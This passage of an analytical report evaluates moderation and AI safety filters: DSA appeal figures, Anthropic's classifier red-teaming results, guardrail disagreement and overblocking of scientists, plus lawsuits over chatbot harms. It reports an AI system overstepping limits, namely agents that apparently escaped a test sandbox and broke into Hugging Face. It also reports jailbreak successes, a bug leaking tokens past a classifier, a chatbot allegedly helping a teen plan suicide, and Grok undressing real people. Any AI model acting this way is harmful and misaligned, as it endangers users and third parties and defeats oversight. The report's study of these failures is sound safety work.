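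EFF relies on creators' accounts, which can't show how common this fear is. In the second half of 2023, uploaders contested about 4.3 million claims, and only about one in 320 of those ended with a removal after a failed appeal. But even a small risk can deter someone who depends on a channel. Suppose a channel earns $50,000 a year and the disputed claim is worth $20. Counting only one year's income, disputing the claim loses the owner money on average if it adds more than a 1-in-2,500 chance of losing the channel.

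YouTube's data give EFF some further support. Of the uploaders who lost an appeal, 84% cancelled it or deleted the video before a removal took effect. Some may have realised they were wrong, but people who were right and feared a strike would do the same. YouTube could find out which explanation is more common by having independent lawyers examine a random sample of abandoned appeals.

### What the Digital Services Act added

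The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how platforms moderate content of every kind, including nudity, fraud and hate speech. Article 17 of the Act requires a platform that restricts a user's content or account to state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. This is a different provision from Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which concerns upload filters.

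Article 20 entitles users to complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform may not decide these complaints by software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the procedure covers missed violations as well as wrongful blocks. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

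Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the number of complaints they received, the number of decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms report twice a year. At first every company chose its own format, so the Commission prescribed a common template. The first reports to use it appeared in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. They break down removals by category and separate automated decisions from human ones, which makes it easier to compare platforms. However, the template doesn't define how to measure accuracy.

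Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Act began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, or almost 50 million. Without a right to complain, many of those mistakes would have stood. The 30% figure covers only the decisions that users appealed.

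A reversal rate also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 lawful posts by mistake and judge every appeal correctly. On the first, an appeal takes one click, so 5,000 people appeal, including 900 who were wronged, and the platform reverses 18% of the decisions appealed. The second requires a long form, so only 100 people appeal, 80 of whom were wronged, and it reverses 80%. The second platform made as many mistakes as the first but corrected far fewer. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a high reversal rate alone that a filter is bad or that an appeals system is good. Rewarding high rates could also favor platforms that discourage people from appealing.

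### Appeals to an independent body

A platform that reviews its own decisions may be too slow to admit mistakes, so independent bodies are a useful check. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its remit. Its staff compare each decision with the platform's own rules. Copyright is outside its remit, so its results are not evidence about Content ID.

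| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

These rates come from a very unusual set of cases. Almost half of the reviewed decisions concern complaints that a platform had left hate speech online. Three campaigning organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Their success shows that platforms miss a good deal of fairly clear hate speech, especially in smaller languages such as Slovak. But these cases can't be used to estimate the proportion missed, because such groups choose posts they believe break the rules.

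The platforms also influence which cases the centre can examine, because it usually needs them to send the disputed content. If a platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of the total, without anyone judging whether the platform was right. Adding these to the cases the platforms lost after review would give an overturn rate of 88%, but that figure wouldn't measure how often the platforms were wrong.

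Most default decisions concern suspended accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspensions and supplied the content in fewer than 100. The low overturn rate for suspensions is therefore weak evidence that Meta suspends accounts carefully. The rate would be misleadingly low if Meta sent mainly cases it could defend, or too high if it sent mainly embarrassing ones.

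Winning an appeal often changes little for users. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to handle a case, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions for the three campaigning organisations. The Act requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions that they implement, but the centre says it still doesn't receive consistent data on this.

### Accuracy figures from TikTok and Meta

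Some platforms publish an accuracy figure as well as removal counts. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content*. Automated systems made 93.8% of the removals without prior human review, and TikTok reported that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate.

Automated systems therefore removed about 105 million items. If 2.4% of those removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. An accuracy of 97.6% may well be good for a filter of this size, but it still leaves many people with a reason to complain.

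This calculation treats the 97.6% as precision, the share of removals that were justified. That is correct if reviewers rechecked a random sample of removals. If TikTok counted every removal as accurate unless someone appealed successfully, the figure would have the same weakness as YouTube's dispute rate, and the true number of wrong removals would probably be higher.

The trend is also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. Six months later, the number of removals had quadrupled and the share of errors had tripled. But the later total includes comments for the first time, and a short comment is probably harder to judge than a video. Separate figures for videos and comments would show whether TikTok became less accurate or just started counting harder content.

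Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to give the worldwide precision of the company's removals, meaning the share that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of all the content people had produced, which could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts and comments.

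Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its mistake rate was consistent, except for a very brief period when a bug caused wrong removals to more than double. If wrong removals double for two days in a 90-day quarter, the quarterly total rises by only about 2%. A regulator who receives only the quarterly average will therefore miss a failure that a developer who checks daily will notice.

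### Counts and judgements

Max Davy, an Oxford Internet Institute researcher who used to work on content moderation at Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Digital Services Act requires the wrong figures. He distinguishes operational metrics, which count things like removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, which require people to judge whether the decisions were right. Evaluation metrics include precision, recall and prevalence, which is the share of all content, or of the content users view, that breaks the rules.

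Davy's main example is Meta's enforcement against nudity. In late 2024, the number of posts Meta acted on roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more nudity, the filter may have become better at finding it, or Meta may have started removing more innocent posts. The total number of appeals stayed level, which seems to be evidence against the last explanation. But the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrong removals rose at least somewhat. To find out how much, Davy would need the precision of those removals before and after the change. The overall precision that Meta published a year later can't be used for this, because it combines nudity with everything else.

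An expert group that Facebook had commissioned made the same point in 2019. It wanted the company to publish reversal rates along with precision and recall, and warned against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy. Davy suspects that the Act's drafters mistakenly started from the figures companies already published. In 2020 the Commission asked companies what those figures were, and the final list of required figures closely resembles the one in that questionnaire. The one exception is the duty to publish indicators of accuracy for automated tools, and Davy considers what platforms have published under it so far essentially meaningless.

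Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate such measurements. The objection is reasonable because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a post is hate speech or satire. Meta later reported, for example, that measured nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025 from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.09% and 0.11%, and attributed the increase largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If such changes can raise the measured figure by about half, a comparison between two companies with different reviewers may be of very little use.

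Davy replies that Facebook already used these measurements internally. If the company relies on them to run its filter, it can hardly call them useless to everyone else. The ambiguity is a reason to publish how often reviewers disagree, along with precision. If TikTok's reviewers disagreed about 5% of removals, its 2.4% error rate could consist entirely of borderline cases, but if they disagreed about 0.1%, most of the errors would be clear mistakes that a better filter could avoid.

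The Act's list of figures is hard to change because legislators wrote it into the law itself. Davy therefore hopes to get the missing figures from the largest platforms' annual risk reports and independent audits, and from the internal data that the Act lets approved researchers access.

Measuring a filter's precision takes little work. A random sample of 1,000 blocked items is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points, however many items the filter blocks. At two minutes an item, reviewing the sample takes 33 hours. Copyright takes longer, since a reviewer has to find out who owns a song and whether the uploader has a licence. But even at an hour per claim, one lawyer could check 1,000 Content ID claims in about six months. That would be a small expense compared with the more than $12 billion YouTube had paid rightsholders through the system by the end of 2024.

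Recall is much harder to measure, because somebody has to find the misses. On a social network, users can see a harmful post and report it. Only the user sees a private conversation with an AI model, and a user who got dangerous help has no reason to report it. In the earlier example of a model that receives 100 million requests a day, the filter misses 50 harmful requests, or about one in every two million requests it lets through. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those requests would almost certainly find no misses. To estimate recall, a developer has to test the filter on requests already known to be harmful and count how many get through.

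## How well AI safety filters perform in tests and in use

Anthropic tests its filters for harmful requests partly by paying outsiders to attack its models. Its papers on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it trains from a written set of rules, report how often the filters miss harmful requests, how often they refuse ordinary ones, and how much computing power they use. A filter can do well on any one of these measures without being useful, since blocking every request would eliminate misses, and switching the filter off would eliminate both refusals and the use of computing power.

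### The 2025 classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the filter. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the unguarded model gave.

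The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers concede is impractical. For the second version, they expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The rules used in that version's main test covered only chemical weapons.

| Version | Result of attacks | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
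|---|---|---|---|
| No classifiers | 86% of prepared attacks succeeded | baseline | none |
| Prototype, four kinds of weapon | no universal jailbreak in about 4,700 hours | about 44% | high |
| Second version, chemical weapons only | 4.4% of prepared attacks succeeded | 0.38 percentage points above baseline | 23.7% |

The second version had an easier task than the prototype. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38 percentage points in the table. A regulator who compared two developers' refusal rates without checking what their filters cover would penalize the developer whose filter covers more kinds of weapon.

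The increase of 0.38 percentage points is also uncertain. It amounts to about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant, meaning the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the rate is right, a million conversations would bring 3,800 additional refusals. The paper reports that the increase is more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

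Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed by replaying a tenth of the attackers' prompts against different set-ups. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Trained refusal reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Trained refusal may look weaker here than it is, because the participants wrote their prompts to get past it. Even so, these figures give little support for relying on trained refusal alone to stop determined people.

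One apparent success against the filter came from a programming error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would not have found this error, so auditors need to test the product that users receive.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the company set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an amateur who wants to build a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an amateur needs ten detailed answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, he gets all ten about 0.6% of the time.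 With the same chance per answer, a trained chemist who lacks only two answers gets both 36% of the time. Counting only universal jailbreaks is reasonable for judging protection against amateurs, but much less informative about protection against experts.

### A week of public attack

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers meant to block help with chemical weapons. Over one week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours and made more than 300,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

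The company had just reported that its classifiers stopped more than 95% of prepared attacks. Both results can be true because a prepared prompt stays the same after a refusal, while a person changes the next attempt and needs to succeed only once. Developers also test only the kinds of attack they can think of. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by testing on 5,681 attempts built with techniques kept out of the training data, but they still had to come up with those techniques. A rate from a fixed test set therefore overstates how well a filter protects against people who adapt.

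The 4.4% also does not measure the filter's miss rate in daily use. The researchers had discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, so the test set contains only attacks that work. Someone who knows no jailbreaks and asks how to make a nerve agent is probably much easier to stop.

The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate people who repeatedly trigger them. However, the top prize was $20,000, and a government with a weapons programme could spend far more on an attack.

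OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra has separate sections on "static" jailbreak evaluations and "multiturn" ones, which cover longer conversations. This division is sensible because a single average could hide that a filter stops prepared prompts but weakens over a long exchange.

### How much effort it takes to break a filter

Researchers can also measure a filter by how much work it takes to defeat. Cunningham and colleagues did this for four successive designs. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

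| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per million attempts | Live queries refused | Compute (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

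The clearest improvement is in how much extra computing the classifiers need. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. Developers could once have argued that good classifiers were too expensive, but that argument is now much weaker, at least for those that can build such probes into their own models.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between tests. The final system is probably harder to break than the first, but the results do not establish that it is almost four times harder.

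Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the second is the share of all queries that the filter refused in one month. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design with their own thresholds, it refused 0.073% of queries. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it. The company's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", but the figure in the paper includes all refused queries, some of which may have been harmful.

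The time attackers needed is also useful to a regulator, because a success rate on prepared prompts doesn't measure it. Four universal jailbreaks of the first design took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers needed 30 hours to find the final system's one vulnerability, which was not universal. A filter that takes 30 hours to break will stop most people who are just curious or angry. It also gives the developer time to notice someone who triggers the classifiers repeatedly over a week.

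These times depend heavily on who is attacking. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its American counterpart also attacked versions of the filters, but the published rates cover the company's own programme. A law requiring a filter to withstand a certain number of hours of attack would have to specify the attackers' skill, tools and knowledge of the system.

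The time it takes to break a filter also measures only the first discovery. If the finder publishes a jailbreak that took 30 hours to develop, the next person can copy it in a minute. The time to break a filter is therefore most useful when reported with the time the developer takes to repair it. Suppose two filters each take 30 hours to break and the finders publish the jailbreaks immediately. If one developer fixes the weakness in a day and the other takes two months, the second filter leaves the public exposed for about 60 times as long.

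Some successful attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An evaluation that counts every bypass equally does not distinguish competent answers from confused ones. The difference between the two attacks also suggests that attackers may find methods that degrade answers less.

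### The models released in 2026

Anthropic's newer models have filters that cover more than weapons. In its safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable than its predecessor. The filter will therefore still block some benign uses. It produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but is more likely to trigger than the filter on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

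That combination is consistent with reasonable care, since a more capable model can do more harm when its filter misses a harmful request. But "fewer than at launch" is an easy standard to meet when the launch filter blocked almost all biology queries. And readers can learn little from a search that found no critical jailbreak unless they know who searched, for how long, and what counts as critical.

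SecureBio, an outside organization, tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in the weeks before the model's release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants, including one with OpenAI's biological classifiers turned off. An early version of that variant rarely refused a benchmark's requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused all of them throughout testing.

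SecureBio found the weakness because OpenAI let it turn one layer off. An auditor who tested only the finished product would have missed it, recording perfect refusals both before and after the repair, because layers that back each other up also hide each other's failures. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, received preliminary findings four days later, and supplied updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. Developers can evidently make such tests and repairs within a normal release schedule.

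If a filter refuses every request on one benchmark, that is good evidence that it recognizes a known kind of request. But the benchmark is a fixed test, with the limits described above, so the result is weak evidence about how long the filter would keep working against people who change their requests to get past it.

### Guardrails that disagree

Many smaller developers use ready-made filters called guardrails, which are models that label a text safe or unsafe. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails of about the same size on 308,308 sentences from the web. The three were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which its developers had released with a safety benchmark.

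The researchers measured agreement between guardrails with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Two guardrails with a low kappa can still agree on most sentences, because most are obviously harmless, but they often flag different sentences.

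Much of the disagreement between filters seems to come from their different rules. Stranisci and colleagues tested sentences that several older filters for training data had all passed. Intellectual property and privacy made up 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's labels concerned toxicity and how the text represents people. Qwen3Guard's second-largest category was politically sensitive content. A developer could truthfully claim to use an established guardrail after installing any of the three, but the choice would greatly affect what users can write about. Installing a well-known filter is therefore weak evidence of care unless its rules fit the product.

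Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. This figure does not measure how often guardrails are wrong in use, because the students were deciding whether to delete text from training data, not whether a chatbot should answer a request. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other in only 85% of cases, so even an ideal filter would have had an average error rate of at least 7.5% when measured against both of them.

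The audit also suggests that errors may be more common for some groups than others. Among sentences that at least one of the older filters had flagged, all three guardrails flagged those mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning people who are not transgender. Some of those sentences may have been harmful, so the ratio alone does not prove bias, but it gives developers a reason to measure wrong blocks separately for each group.

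### Who gets blocked by mistake

A low overall rate can include a high rate in a single field, as with classical recordings on YouTube. Suppose 1% of the requests to a model concern biology, and the filter refuses 5% of those and nothing else. It then refuses 0.05% of all traffic, the same share as Anthropic's final system, but a biologist who asks 20 biology questions a day will be refused about once a day.

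Anthropic says its August 2026 update to Fable 5 reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. Users should see fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. But the filter still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

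An 85% reduction in diverted requests does not show how many dangerous requests the filter misses. For example, if the old filter diverted 1,000 biology requests a day and the new one diverts 150, another 850 now get through. That is a pure gain if all 850 are harmless, but if one comes from someone trying to make a pathogen, the new filter has missed a dangerous request while allowing 849 useful answers. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change. A developer may have good reasons to keep detailed results from attackers, but it could share those results with an auditor in confidence.

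Benchmarks of wrong refusals can help find such problems. One benchmark, OR-Bench, consists of prompts that sound harmful but are safe to answer. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds using OR-Bench and WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. They allowed the filter to add up to 0.5 percentage points of wrong refusals on WildChat's longer conversations, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench. In effect, they decided in advance to accept a tenfold larger increase in the rate of wrong refusals for innocent questions about alarming subjects.

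Some extra mistakes are hard to avoid on these subjects, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap most there. But the company chooses the ratio, and few users would guess it from the overall refusal rate. Exam questions can also serve as a benchmark, because standard medical questions are clearly harmless. Okonkwo and colleagues used such questions and found that Fable 5's refusals clustered in basic science.

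The choice of classifier also affects which fields have more harmless requests flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe resisted attacks nearly as well as a small separate classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Their final system partly corrects for this by sending suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. A developer who used only the probe to save computation would get most of the protection but would flag more of scientists' harmless requests.

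Security researchers face the same ambiguity, since testing a company's defenses and attacking them can involve the same request. Anthropic's wider margin for Fable 5.1 therefore particularly burdens these researchers, who try to find weaknesses before criminals do. Some of its wrong blocks may lead to harm if they delay the repair of a flaw.

Anthropic promises to notify blocked users of a fallback, but these users have little recourse. Its August announcement invites feedback but describes no way to appeal an individual block. OpenAI lets users appeal decisions about their accounts, which are less common than refusals but more serious. An appeal that takes a week would do little for a virologist with an urgent question, so a filter that recognizes legitimate users would help her more than a complaint procedure.

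### Verified access

Some errors happen because the text of a request doesn't reveal who sent it. Under verified or trusted access, developers get part of this information by checking users' identity and work in advance, then apply a more permissive filter to those they approve. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a life-sciences model.

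Anthropic (2026) released the same model as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, the version for general use. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. This lets the company offer the model's full abilities to selected users while keeping the filter for everyone else.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people send the same sentence about growing a virus and one of them means harm. Suppose the developer can verify 900 of the 999 honest users. If it answers those 900 and blocks everyone else, it still stops the malicious user, and wrong blocks fall from 999, the number if it blocked everyone, to 99. Better analysis of the sentence could not achieve this, because all 1,000 users send the same one. But if the malicious user steals a verified scientist's password, the more permissive filter for verified users lets him through.

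Verifying users moves part of the error from the filter to the admission process, where a developer can wrongly admit a dangerous applicant or reject an honest one. Independent researchers, students and scientists in countries with few well-known institutions will probably find it hardest to prove who they are. Some people also have good reasons not to tell an AI company who they are and what they work on.

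Vetting users is weakest against the most capable adversaries. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. A government laboratory can supply real scientists, real publications and a plausible project, so it may pass checks that would stop an amateur. Developers should therefore keep monitoring the people they have approved, and may still need to block a few kinds of request for everyone.

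A fair evaluation of verified access needs at least four figures: how many people apply, how many honest applicants the developer rejects, how long approval takes, and how often verified accounts misuse the model. Without them, a regulator cannot tell whether the developer has solved its overblocking problem or only let a few large institutions avoid it. Anthropic's August announcement commits the company to expanding verified access but includes none of these figures.

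### Delaying a release until the filter improves

A developer can also delay a model's release until its filters improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a plan for regulating advanced AI and described steps the company had already taken. One was to pause the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

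This pause in releases is separate from Anthropic's delay in training its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic postponed the training by at least six weeks and that no specific incident prompted this. The pause in releases depends on whether the classifiers improve, so it may be shorter or longer than the training delay.

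Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a very broad filter because it did not want to delay the model for everyone, but in November it accepted a delay. Both decisions can be reasonable. If the main problem is that the classifier can't separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, a broad filter can protect the public because the company can block both. A broad filter helps less if attackers can disguise a dangerous request as something it allows. The quoted explanation does not identify which problem the company found.

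Delaying a release is also a burden, which the Hand formula can include. A delay blocks every use of the new model, harmful or harmless, although people can go on using the old one. Waiting makes most sense when the new model could add a great deal of danger and a few weeks' work would produce a much better filter. There is little reason to wait if the filter would improve just as fast after release, or if a competitor's model with weaker safeguards would attract the same users in the meantime.

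Amodei says that developers can't reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them very small with the right choices, and that when one company adopts good practices, others copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts the first point more than he argues for it, and calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He worries most that Anthropic encourages other companies to race toward more powerful AI while it encourages them to be careful.

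Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company announced the pause amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and that its shares jumped on the news. A one-day rise can have many causes, and investors may have liked other parts of the announcement, but the jump is some evidence that investors don't always punish a company for putting safety before a launch.

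Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect them. Under that rule, Anthropic's decision could matter in court, because a developer that released a model after finding that its classifiers fell short of its own standard would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. The same rule could discourage other developers from writing down a standard, unless the law requires one.

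The sentence announcing the pause doesn't specify the standard. It may be a number of hours the filter must withstand attack, a maximum miss rate on a test set, or the judgement of a few senior employees. But Anthropic must have compared its classifiers with something to conclude they fell short. If the company trusts that measure enough to hold back a product, a regulator can reasonably ask to see it, as with Facebook's internal accuracy figures.

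## Lawsuits and enforcement over AI filters that failed

Several American families have sued AI companies over deaths they blame on weak safeguards, and public authorities have also brought cases. The best-known cases have settled or are still pending, so they are better evidence of what claimants and enforcers consider careless than of how good a filter the law requires.

### Two teenagers' deaths

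Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide after long conversations, some of them sexual, with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, for negligence and for selling a defective product, among other claims. She complained mainly about missing safeguards. The app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report a conversation, and didn't let users exclude indecent content.

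The companies argued that a chatbot's output is speech that users have a right to receive, that the app is a service and not a product, and that they owed Setzer no duty of care. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her finding that the defendants, "by releasing Character A.I. to the public, created a foreseeable risk of harm". A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so Conway decided that the companies would owe a duty if Garcia proved her facts, and left open whether they had breached it.

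A trial will probably never answer that question. The companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned after the 2025 ruling that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope.

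Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and offered to help him write a suicide note. The case is partly about trained refusal. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the family's amended complaint, traces the failure to OpenAI's guidelines for the model. Until 2024, the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 the company weakened the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to "take care in risky situations".

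The family says OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged. The guidelines show the wording but not the motive, and there is a reasonable case for dropping flat refusals. A suicidal person who is told "I can't answer that" may have nobody else to talk to, so a wrong block can be dangerous too. That supports letting the model keep talking to the person, but not letting it help with a suicide attempt.

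The family also relies on chat records that, according to the family, show Raine going from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, with the share containing self-harm language rising from 1.6% to 17%. That would be about 50 such chats a day in April, compared with one or fewer in January. A filter that scored each message separately might have passed many of them, but anyone monitoring the account would have seen the change.

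OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says that Raine had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also says he broke its rules, including one against bypassing safety measures (Gizmodo). The family's lawyer replied that the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

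The 100 referrals could help either side, because they are evidence both that the safeguard worked many times and that the system detected the danger many times. A jury may ask why the hundredth warning led only to another referral.

A San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers expected four more to join in October. The Raines' claims remain allegations. California Attorney General Rob Bonta took a position in 2025 that resembles a duty of effort. *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes him as saying that perfection is "impossible" but that Raine's death was "avoidable".

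### Grok's images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, and Grok often complied. Many users asked openly, which ruled out the usual excuse that an attacker had disguised the request. The complaint against X and Grok's developer, xAI, is that the filter was missing or far too loose.

RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that the British investigation began on 12 January 2026 and that X also has duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom, the British regulator, said its task was to judge whether a service has taken "appropriate steps" to protect people from illegal content. This standard again tests the company's effort, although the victims had done nothing except appear in a photograph.

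After opening an investigation, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before it can make a finding. In October 2026 it warned X again, over illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

xAI promised to improve its safeguards. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit images on the Grok platform. Hosting an old image and generating a new one are different failures. A better filter on requests prevents new images, but somebody still has to find and delete the old ones.

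Women depicted in such images have also brought a proposed class action against xAI. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as reported in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling does not decide whether xAI was careless.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out in July. During a cybersecurity test, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safeguards at issue are isolation and monitoring, and no filter between a user and a model failed. The case is still relevant to filters because it concerns what a developer should do about safeguards it knows are imperfect.

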